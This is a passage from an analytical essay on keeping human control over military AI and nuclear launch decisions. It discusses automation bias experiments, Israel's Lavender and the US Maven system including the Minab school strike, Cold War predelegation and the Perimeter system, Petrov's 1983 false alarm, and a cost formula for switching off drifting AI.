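The first direct experiment on a military group is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they did ten timed ones, with either seven or ten seconds to look. They then usually received advice from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether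 the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested.

The main results cover the five easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. Among trials with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences such as age and skill, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the source was described as well tested, while whether it was a machine or a person made little difference. Relying on the label is sensible if it is accurate, but a label can also make people trust a system that performs well in tests and badly in war.

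Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than trust. That figure is probably too high. They say they looked at cases where the AI's advice contradicted a person's first answer, but their totals of 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets are close to the number of easier rounds in which each group would have received any AI advice (about 1,560 and 524). If the totals include all those rounds, many of the apparent rejections came from people who were already right, received advice that matched their answer, and kept it. The finding about wrong advice still holds. The cadets were better at the task, so they had more right answers to abandon.

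The experiment supports the idea that trained people check machines better, though it cannot show which part of the cadets' education helped. The two surveys were also three years apart, and young volunteers earning a little course credit may behave differently from officers in a war. More importantly, the experiment left out everything Hill and Gerras worry about. It took about 12 minutes, no queue built up, and the advice was wrong about half the time, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy, so an officer who has approved 200 good recommendations in a row is poorly prepared to catch a bad one.

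### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts by six intelligence officers of Lavender, software that rated how likely a resident of Gaza was to be a militant. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 people. Hill and Gerras quote two of its users. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The other said the targets never ended, because another 36,000 were always waiting.

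The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would meet international law and its own rules. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. The officers are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check either version. Both could be partly true if the rules required an independent examination but tired officers spent only 20 seconds on it.

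If the officer's account is right, commanders chose the pace. Reviewing 36,000 people at 20 seconds each takes 200 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 18,000 hours, which 60 officers working ten hours a day could finish in a month. The war lasted far longer, and a suspect's identity, unlike a launcher's position, does not change in ten minutes. Commanders could have kept a real check by accepting fewer strikes in the first weeks.

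The accounts also suggest that automation bias was only part of the problem. According to +972, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then approved its wide use. If that rate held, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Officers who knew this and approved the names anyway were following a policy. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when senior officers write procedures that call for more trust in a system than it deserves, the fault is theirs, and training the staff will not fix it.

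### Maven in Iran

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite and drone images, radar and intercepted communications on one map and draws yellow boxes around possible targets. Maven also picked out the unit best placed to strike and suggested routes and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, ten times what was possible before. Brian Hudson writes in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

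People still approve the strikes, and CSIS thinks that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. There is a good argument for this. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the programme, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. An analyst who worked on a target for an hour therefore spent less than two minutes analysing the data. If software cut the collecting to two minutes, she could analyse the data for ten and still finish five times as fast.

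Whether she gets those ten minutes depends on how many targets her superiors want. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. If each of the 20 works 12 hours a day, they have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that large language models had raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, which would leave the same 20 people less than three minutes per target. Central Command, which ran the war, may have used many more reviewers, but Manson also said that the ability to verify the results was eroding.

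The most closely studied failure came on the first day, 28 February, when missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. A preliminary American inquiry reportedly found the United States responsible.

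Reports of that inquiry broadly agree that the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and that the main American targeting database still listed it as a Guard Corps site. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground there for years. Some analysts had noticed, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, describes an analyst's note that went unseen because the systems involved did not share data.

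The part AI played is still disputed. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry blamed rushed timelines, heavy reliance on AI and old intelligence, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its report and planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The most defensible reading so far is in Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which holds that AI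 did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify such failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgments.

If Petraeus is right, Minab is a clear example of an approval that checked nothing. According to Semafor, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Ten more minutes with the same record would not have helped. In 2003, two Patriot batteries confirmed each other's mistake in a similar way. A human check can work only if the person can see something that the machine's answer does not depend on.

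Minab also does not fit premise (1), that some fighting leaves no time to decide. Buildings do not move, so analysts could have examined this one before the war began. Surprise may have been a reason to strike many places on the first morning, but not to leave old records unchecked.

Another explanation is that the Pentagon had cut the staff who worked to reduce civilian harm. Lawfare reports that the Biden administration had hired about 166 of them across the department. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme, which had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, in 2025. Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). If a tenth of the staff handles ten times as many strikes,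 each person has a hundred times the work. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions, which an army without AI could also commit.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). That month, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported that Central Command had tightened its procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence. This is nearly the opposite of what commanders did in 2003, when they took away Patriot's authority to fire. Using more AI may be reasonable, because software can compare thousands of old and new photographs without lapses in attention. But AI verification would repeat the error if it relied on the same database.

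It is hard to tell how much human approvals achieve without good records. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had helped to choose the targets, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Shabibi (2026) found no evidence in *Maven's dawn* that early AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which rose after the targeting was introduced. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the increase cannot be attributed to the software alone.

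### Saving the check for where it counts

One reply to premise (3) is that people need not check every order equally. A commander could let machines handle reversible orders, such as moving a surveillance drone or jamming a radio, and have people check irreversible ones, such as strikes. This works well for a headquarters whose decisions are mostly reversible, but it helps less with Maven or Lavender, where most of the queue is proposed strikes.

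The staff could still divide their time unevenly. With the 240 hours in the earlier example, they could spend 90 minutes on each of the 100 most doubtful targets and six minutes on each of the other 900, but it is hard to know which 100 those are. A rule that put targets labeled "military compound" in the six-minute group would have put the Minab school there. A rule based on the age of the latest photograph, or on whether anyone had compared it with an earlier one, would probably have flagged the school for longer review, because neither test depends on the label being right.

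A person also adds more when she has a better view than the machine. Air Force Times reports that the Ukrainian drone companies it spoke to leave the final strike decision to an operator. One of them said automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The article also cites dated Pentagon figures, from 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. A drone pilot watching live video sees the vehicle a few seconds before the strike, whereas a reviewer at Minab may have seen only a database entry. This advantage will shrink as the software improves, and it will last longest where people have information the software lacks.

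Spot checks are another way out of the queue. Suppose a separate team takes 50 strikes at random each day and spends an hour on each. If 10% of the strikes are mistakes that an hour's work would reveal, the team has about a one in 200 chance of finding none that day. If only 1% are mistakes, it finds none on about three days in five, so it needs several days to be confident of finding one. The checks don't slow the fighting, and they show the commander how often her system fails. But they don't protect the people killed in the meantime, and a commander may accept the error rate they reveal, as the Israeli officers say theirs did.

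### Command by limits

Hepworth and colleagues would replace approval of individual actions with limits set in advance, like those officers give subordinates. They criticise "meaningful human control", the usual standard in debates about autonomous weapons, for assuming that machines have little autonomy and that people must manage them closely. The commander would also assign roles and keep monitoring the operation. As with bundled approval, one human decision would cover many strikes, but the commander would make it openly and with time to think.

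The proposal's comparison of machines with subordinates is its weak part. Officers trust subordinates partly because subordinates share their understanding of the purpose, can question an order, and answer for what they do. Hepworth and colleagues judge that several principles of this style of command apply to machines only in some contexts. Stating a purpose does little good if the machine misunderstands it. The commander in the opening example had stated her priorities, and her software still chased towed guns.

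Limits on targeting software are more reliable than stated purposes because a separate, simple program can enforce them. A commander could cap the share of drones sent at towed guns at one in ten. The software would then have to find other targets or leave drones on the ground, and she would not need to approve each flight. It might send too many drones at trucks instead, and she would need to add another cap once she noticed.

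Limits on place or time are more reliable than limits on the type of target, which fail when the software misidentifies the target, as Patriot's did. A weapon that may strike only inside a certain area between midnight and four in the morning will not hit a school outside that area, even if the software misidentifies the school. A list of forbidden sites also protects against misidentification, provided that people compile it from sources other than the targeting database. Public information, for example, already showed a school at Minab.

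So premise (3) is true of approving fast proposals one by one, but not of human control in general. People can keep a good deal of control over fast systems by deciding beforehand where, when and how much they may strike, and then checking samples of what they did. The drawback is that the systems can't strike targets outside those limits. A launcher that drives across the boundary gets away, and a commander who is losing will want to move the boundary. Unless somebody outside her headquarters has to agree, she can do that about as easily as the officers in Hill and Gerras's account change their settings.

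## Why nuclear launch decisions have stayed with humans

A commander who is losing can easily change the limits on her own weapons, but the rule that a US president must approve any use of nuclear weapons has mostly held for eighty years. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the US military planned to drop a third atomic bomb on 19 August. President Truman told its leaders not to use another without his explicit approval, according to a paper on The Republic of Agora (2025). Later presidents kept that authority, although some delegated part of it to their commanders.

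Nuclear command is the strongest counterexample to premise (4), that going back to human command means accepting defeat. Leaders under attack would have only minutes to decide, and a wrong decision could kill hundreds of millions of people. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, yet both left launch decisions to humans.

### Twelve minutes, or none

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. American satellites detect the heat of its engines within about a minute. Officers then judge whether the launch is real, connect the president to senior commanders, and describe the attack and the possible responses. A president who decides to retaliate reads out a code to prove their identity, and the Pentagon sends a short order to the launch crews. The crews can launch their missiles within a minute or two, but the missiles must be well clear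 before the attack lands. The table shows an illustrative time in minutes for each step.

| Step | Land-based missile | Missile from a submarine near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detect the launch and judge whether it is real | 4 | 4 |
| Reach the president and senior commanders | 5 | 5 |
| Describe the attack and the options | 2 | 2 |
| Send the order, launch and get clear | 7 | 7 |
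| Left for the decision | 12 | None |

Ground radars cannot detect the missiles until they rise above the horizon. If officers waited for radar to confirm the satellite warning, they might take ten minutes to judge it instead of four, leaving the president six minutes. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

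In late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners feared that these could reach Moscow in under ten minutes, which would leave Soviet leaders less time to decide whether to launch. American officials said the missiles lacked the range.

A person can choose from a list of options in six or twelve minutes, so premise (1), that some fighting leaves less time than a person needs to decide, does not strictly apply to the land-based attack. But nobody can thoroughly investigate a doubtful warning in that time, and a submarine attack might leave no time at all. Both governments therefore had reason to hand the decision to a machine or to someone lower in the chain of command.

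### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always fire on a valid order, because an enemy who doubts that they will may risk an attack. They must also never fire without one. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. The two requirements conflict because, as Scharre told 80,000 Hours, safeguards against an accidental or unauthorised launch also make an authorised launch harder.

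Engineers can reduce the conflict between carrying out valid orders and preventing wrongful launches by using several launch centres and requiring more than one to agree. An American squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles has five underground launch centres, and two of them must normally send the launch command. Suppose each centre has a 90% chance of surviving and working, and a one in 1,000 chance of sending the command wrongly. With a single centre, a valid order would fail one time in ten. With five centres and a two-centre rule, it would fail about one time in 2,000, and the chance of a wrongful launch would fall to about one in 100,000.

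These figures depend on the centres failing independently, but a false order from above would reach all five at once, and their crews would have no reason to doubt it. The launch centres are therefore an easier problem than making sure that somebody entitled to give the order is alive and correctly informed.

### Eisenhower's instructions

If one bomb on Washington could kill everyone entitled to order retaliation, an enemy would have a reason to strike there first. A president can reduce that temptation by letting commanders retaliate on their own, but each of them could then also start a nuclear war by mistake.

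Dwight Eisenhower authorized senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left too little time to consult the president or made it impossible. A 1956 policy paper, *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (reproduced by The President and the Bomb), had left it to the president to decide what authority to give in advance. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), Eisenhower began with the air defence of American territory, where time was shortest. In May 1957 he approved broader guidelines, and officials then spent about two years drafting the instructions for senior commanders.

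Besides nuclear attacks, the instructions covered a "major assault" on large American forces abroad, without saying that the assault had to be nuclear. As Burr points out, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war if Warsaw Pact tanks had overrun his troops.

Eisenhower tried to contain the danger of delegating authority to use nuclear weapons by wording the instructions carefully and limiting who received them. He tightened the drafts so that no one could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he told officials that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and their authority lapsed as soon as they could reach the president or a successor. An order to Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, covered the loss of all contact with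 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The declassified part, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, applies only if a nuclear attack "has in fact occurred" and approved procedures have authenticated it, so a radar warning alone would not have been enough.

The safeguards still depended on a few officers reading the instructions as Eisenhower meant them. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President John F. Kennedy that a commander who could not reach Washington might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Documents in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) show that top commanders held advance authority in the early 1960s.

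Presidents Kennedy and Johnson limited the military's freedom to use nuclear weapons on its own. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that troops could not fire them without a code from above. In October 1968 Johnson changed the instructions for an attack in which the president died or went missing. The old instructions called for an all-out nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one had attacked and even if the attack was conventional. Johnson's version allowed a smaller response against the attacker alone and required a conventional response to a conventional attack.

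The United States thus took back, in the middle of the Cold War, authority that it had delegated for the sake of speed. It could do so more safely by then because destroying Washington would no longer have prevented retaliation. Since 1961 the Air Force had always kept a general in the air with the means to order a launch, and by 1967 the Navy had 41 submarines armed with nuclear missiles. These measures removed the best argument against Johnson's change, though the timing alone does not prove that they were his reason for making it.

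### The crew in the bunker

Soviet planners had the same fear in the early 1980s and considered letting a machine order retaliation by itself. They rejected that design and instead built Perimeter, known in the West as the "dead hand", which entered service in 1985. The main accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who worked on it, and the American journalist David Hoffman.

In those accounts, Perimeter stays inactive until senior leaders switch it on in a crisis. It then monitors for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checks whether its links to the military leadership still work. If it detects explosions and the links are dead, it passes launch authority to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They can fire rockets that fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

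Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A general secretary facing an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Like the declassified part of the order to Strategic Air Command, Perimeter responded to explosions, which are much harder to misread than a blip on a screen.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) nevertheless call the dead hand a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The defence website War on the Rocks also takes seriously the possibility of Russia automating nuclear use. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed, but outsiders do not know how it works now.

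The crew may also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. By the time the officers received authority, their sensors would have reported nuclear explosions and they would have lost contact with their superiors. They would have no outside source to consult and every reason to think their country was being destroyed. They could still refuse, which a machine could not, but the system's design gave them little basis for doing so.

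### Five missiles in 1983

One night in September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker outside Moscow when a satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov doubted the warning because the system was new and because he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar operators told Petrov they saw nothing. He later put the odds that the warning was real at about even, but he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

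A rough calculation suggests that Petrov's doubts were even better founded than he thought. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night was one in 100,000, and the new system gave a false alarm one night in 1,000. An alarm would then be 100 times more likely to be false than real. If half of all false alarms showed only a handful of missiles, and one real attack in 100 began that way, an alarm showing five missiles would be 5,000 times more likely to be false than real. Petrov had reasons to be less confident that the alarm was false, because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard three weeks earlier and relations with Washington were very poor.

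Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, more senior officers and the seriously ill general secretary, Yuri Andropov, would still have had to believe it. By not endorsing the false warning, he kept them from having to find the error themselves in only minutes.

Other false alarms ended because someone could check the warning against another source. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American displays show thousands of incoming missiles, but the satellites and radars that should have detected them had detected nothing. In January 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. The rocket's path soon took it away from Russia.

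These episodes are weak evidence that people are reliable, since after a single failure there would probably have been no later episodes. They are better evidence of what a person needs to catch a machine's mistake. Petrov knew something about the system that its output could not show, and the Americans had a second set of sensors. Reviewers who saw only the old database entry for the school in Minab had neither.

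### Submarines and the value of waiting

Launching on warning, before the incoming missiles land, does less expected harm than waiting only if the probability that the warning is real exceeds C / (C + L). Here C is the harm of launching at a false alarm, and L is the extra harm of having waited if the attack is real. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, which is about the probability Petrov gave. If L is only a hundredth of C, the threshold rises to 99%.

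Forces that can survive a first strike reduce what a country loses by waiting to launch. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how states moved from using nuclear weapons for advantage to maintaining a secure second strike, the assured ability to retaliate after an attack. Submarines are the best way to do this because they are hard for an enemy to find. In recent years the United States has had about 400 silo missiles with one warhead each and about 970 warheads on submarines. If two-thirds of the submarine warheads were at sea, a president who waited might lose all 400 silo missiles and still have about 650 warheads, enough to destroy any country.

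Britain has gone furthest in removing time pressure from the decision. Its nuclear weapons are all on submarines, and each new prime minister writes a letter telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister can take days to write it. As in Hepworth and colleagues' command by limits, a human decides before there is an emergency.

Submarines also undercut premise (2), that the faster side wins. A state whose computers could order an attack in one second would still face retaliation from submarines it could not find, so it would gain little by being faster than its rival's president, and the rival would lose little by leaving the decision to a slower human. This is why premise (4) fails in the nuclear case, not because leaders cared more about human control than about winning.

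Survivable forces have not entirely removed the pressure to launch quickly. Scharre notes that the United States and Russia have both built arsenals that ought to survive a first strike, but a large strike could still leave either side badly disadvantaged. That gives both a reason to launch on warning. Silos are the main cause, because missiles in known, fixed places have to be launched before an attack arrives, while those on submarines do not. China long kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles and accepted that it would retaliate slowly. It has since built hundreds of new silos, and the Pentagon believes it is preparing to launch some missiles on warning.

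AI could make L larger again. Rendall and colleagues report worries that it might locate submarines and mobile launchers, or make possible a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But a government that wrongly believes its submarines can be found may still hurry its decisions.

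### Hiding, digging in and keeping a reserve

Conventional forces can buy time in similar ways. After Israel destroyed much of its air force on the ground in 1967, Egypt built concrete shelters for its aircraft, and Israel could not do the same in 1973. But American laser-guided bombs broke through many of Iraq's shelters in 1991. Ukraine relied more on dispersal in February 2022, moving many aircraft and air defence units shortly before the Russian missiles arrived. Enough survived to keep Russia from controlling the skies.

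Decoys help by using up the enemy's weapons. Suppose an army has 20 rocket launchers and its enemy has 40 missiles, each of which destroys what it hits. Without decoys, the army could lose all 20. If it adds 60 convincing decoys and the enemy fires one missile at each of 40 targets, the army loses ten launchers on average. Reserves do the same on a larger scale, as the Soviet Union's did in 1941.

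The commander in the opening example could apply some of this. If she scattered and dug in her own guns, the enemy launchers her staff had missed would do less damage while the staff matched targets by hand. She could not protect a bridge or a town this way.

Forces that survive an attack are less useful in a conventional war than in a nuclear one. A country can still deter an enemy with a tenth of its nuclear arsenal, and it matters little whether it would retaliate in an hour or the next day. Conventional forces have to protect the country itself, which a tenth of an air force cannot do, and they have to act before the enemy has taken what it came for. In a short war, reserves that survive may arrive too late.

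A warship facing a salvo of supersonic missiles cannot absorb the attack and then decide how to respond, as survivable nuclear forces can, because the missiles will destroy it. Premise (4) is strongest where forces are exposed, hard to replace and needed at once. A military can reduce the number of such forces somewhat by hiding them and spreading them out, but this costs money and makes them harder to supply.

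### Promises on paper

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had said so, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the statement "low-hanging fruit", because leaders were unlikely to give up that decision. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) gives it more weight because it proved that rival powers could agree on the subject at all.

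Neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement, and each has since repeated the principle in its own words. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists a November 2025 white paper in which China called for keeping all relevant weapons under human control, and a May 2026 report in which the United States promised a human in the loop "in all cases". Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan have made similar commitments. But there are no agreed definitions, and the main nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

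President Trump's meetings in Shenzhen in November 2026 added little about nuclear weapons. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they gave no time frame, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

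The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". His remarks, as reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), do not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch would plainly count as a major action. By late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two governments may be able to discuss it at the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that they agreed in September to hold by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

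American commitments differ in how much of the process they cover. The 2024 statement with China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The May 2026 report extends the commitment to keep a human in the loop to informing those decisions as well as executing them. Covering the informing stage matters most for AI, because software is far more likely to help interpret a warning than to carry out a launch.

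### A human in form only

Kimball (2026), director of the Arms Control Association, argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient. Kimball expects AI to shorten the time for judgement and to give leaders lists of responses that leave out creative alternatives. Leaders under stress may also show automation bias. A president could therefore give the order in person, as every policy requires, after a machine had identified the attack, estimated its size and drawn up the options.

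Militaries are already building the links between AI and nuclear command that would make it possible for a machine to decide on a launch. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) says that AI is speeding up nuclear decision-making and improving strategic warning, while adding new vulnerabilities. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American plan to connect nuclear command with a joint command network that relies on AI to interpret incoming data. Neither source shows a machine deciding whether to launch.

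The objection applies even without AI. A president in 1983 also depended on sensors and a short list of prepared options, and could investigate neither in six minutes. But AI might remove the independence of the sources. If one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single error can make them appear to confirm each other, as two Patriot batteries did in 2003. An officer in Petrov's position might then see one high-confidence assessment instead of conflicting data from two instruments.

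Scharre sees a legitimate case for AI here, because faster and more reliable processing could give leaders more time. If software cut the time for judging a launch from four minutes to one, the president in the earlier example would have fifteen minutes instead of twelve. Officers could use some of the added time to read the radar returns themselves before seeing the software's conclusion, and tell the president if they disagreed. The president would then gain less than the full three minutes, which a country with submarines at sea can accept.

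## What it would take to go back

A country with submarines at sea can give its president a few extra minutes to decide because it loses little by waiting. A military that wants to switch off its AI systems similarly has to weigh the continued agency loss from keeping them against the cost of the change and the risk of losing a war it would otherwise have survived.

### A threshold for switching off

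The comparison needs six quantities, all for a single year. The example values are invented, with every harm on a scale where defeat is 100. Here L stands for agency loss, not the harm of waiting as in the launch-on-warning formula.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of avoiding defeat | 100 |
| w | Chance of war during the year | 1 in wartime, 0.05 in peacetime |
| a | Chance of holding out in a war with AI | 0.9 |
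| h | Chance of holding out in a war with people only | 0.3 |
| R | Cost and danger of switching | 5 |
| L | Agency loss during the year | The amount to test |

A military that keeps its AI suffers L, and if war comes it loses with probability 1 − a. Its expected harm is L + w(1 − a)V. A military that goes back to human command pays R and loses a war with probability 1 − h, so its expected harm is R + w(1 − h)V. Going back is better only if the first sum is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

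L > w(a − h)V + R

In wartime the right-hand side is 0.6 × 100 + 5, or 65, so the military does better to keep its AI unless the agency loss exceeds nearly two-thirds of the harm of losing the war. In peacetime the right-hand side is 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 + 5, or 8. A fault that causes an agency loss of 20 a year would therefore justify switching the AI off in peacetime but not in wartime.

The boundary of premise (5), that a state will keep AI systems that drift, therefore moves about eightfold when war begins. This also fits the 2003 withdrawal of Patriot's firing authority. The coalition was going to beat Iraq with or without automatic Patriots, so a and h were nearly equal and the threshold was little more than R.

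Drift can also make an army less likely to win, which lowers *a*. If faults like those in the opening example reduced *a* from 0.9 to 0.5, the wartime threshold would fall from 65 to 25.

Keeping people skilled raises h, which lowers both thresholds:

| Chance of holding out with people only (h) | Wartime threshold | Peacetime threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 6.5 |
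| 0.8 | 15 | 5.5 |

Skill matters far more in wartime than in peacetime, when most of the threshold is the cost of switching, R. Cutting R from 5 to 2 would lower the peacetime threshold from 8 to 5, a larger reduction than a military would get by raising skill, h, from 0.3 to 0.8.

### What the formula leaves out

R is incurred once, whereas L recurs every year, so a military that expected to do without AI for five years could spread R over them. This would lower the peacetime threshold from 8 to 4. But going back might invite an attack. If the yearly chance of war rose from 5% to 8% because a rival saw weakness, the one-year threshold would be about 10.

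Both a and h depend on what the rival does. The value of 0.3 assumes the enemy's AI is still running. If the enemy gave up its AI too, a might be 0.95 and h 0.8, and the wartime threshold would drop from 65 to 20. That is the case for an agreement between rivals, but each would find it hard to check that the other had not kept a copy of the software.

The formula also assumes that the military knows L, but the military may only suspect a fault. Suppose it thinks there is a one in five chance that a system is doing 80 a year of harm, and that otherwise the system does none. The expected harm is 16 a year, which is enough to justify switching the system off in peacetime. In wartime, when a fault is harder to investigate, the military would have to be more than 81% sure of it to justify switching the system off.

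Counting one year at a time can understate the harm of delay. If drift could reach a point where nobody could switch the system off, waiting another year would do more harm than that year's agency loss. Slow damage to h also adds to the harm of waiting, because each year with the AI raises the next year's threshold a little.

### How people lose the skill

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* covers an Army briefing produced after Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. For 12 years the Army had trained the officers who control Patriot's fire to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". The briefing recommended operating the batteries manually, which would have relied on those skills.

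Automation was only part of the cause, because the Army had also changed its mind about which threat mattered. But a battery whose software classifies every track keeps working after its officers can no longer classify tracks themselves, so people have little reason to notice the lost skill until the software misclassifies one.

Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, trace the weakness to the Army's training. The general who commanded Fort Bliss, the Army's air defence centre, had asked for the research because he saw "absolute trust in automation" among crews, and an Army board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills". Drills build what Hawley and Mares call routine expertise, the ability to carry out known procedures. Falling back on people requires adaptive expertise, the ability to notice when a situation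 does not fit the procedure and work out what to do instead.

Adaptive expertise was slow to return even when the Army wanted it back. In 2005 and 2006, about three years after the shootdowns that had made Patriot notorious, Hawley and Mares watched a unit prepare to test the system's new software. The unit completed its training events, but its crews did not reach their performance targets.

The best measurement of how quickly such skills can fade comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish clinics did without AI, before and after the clinics introduced software that points out suspicious growths. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time.

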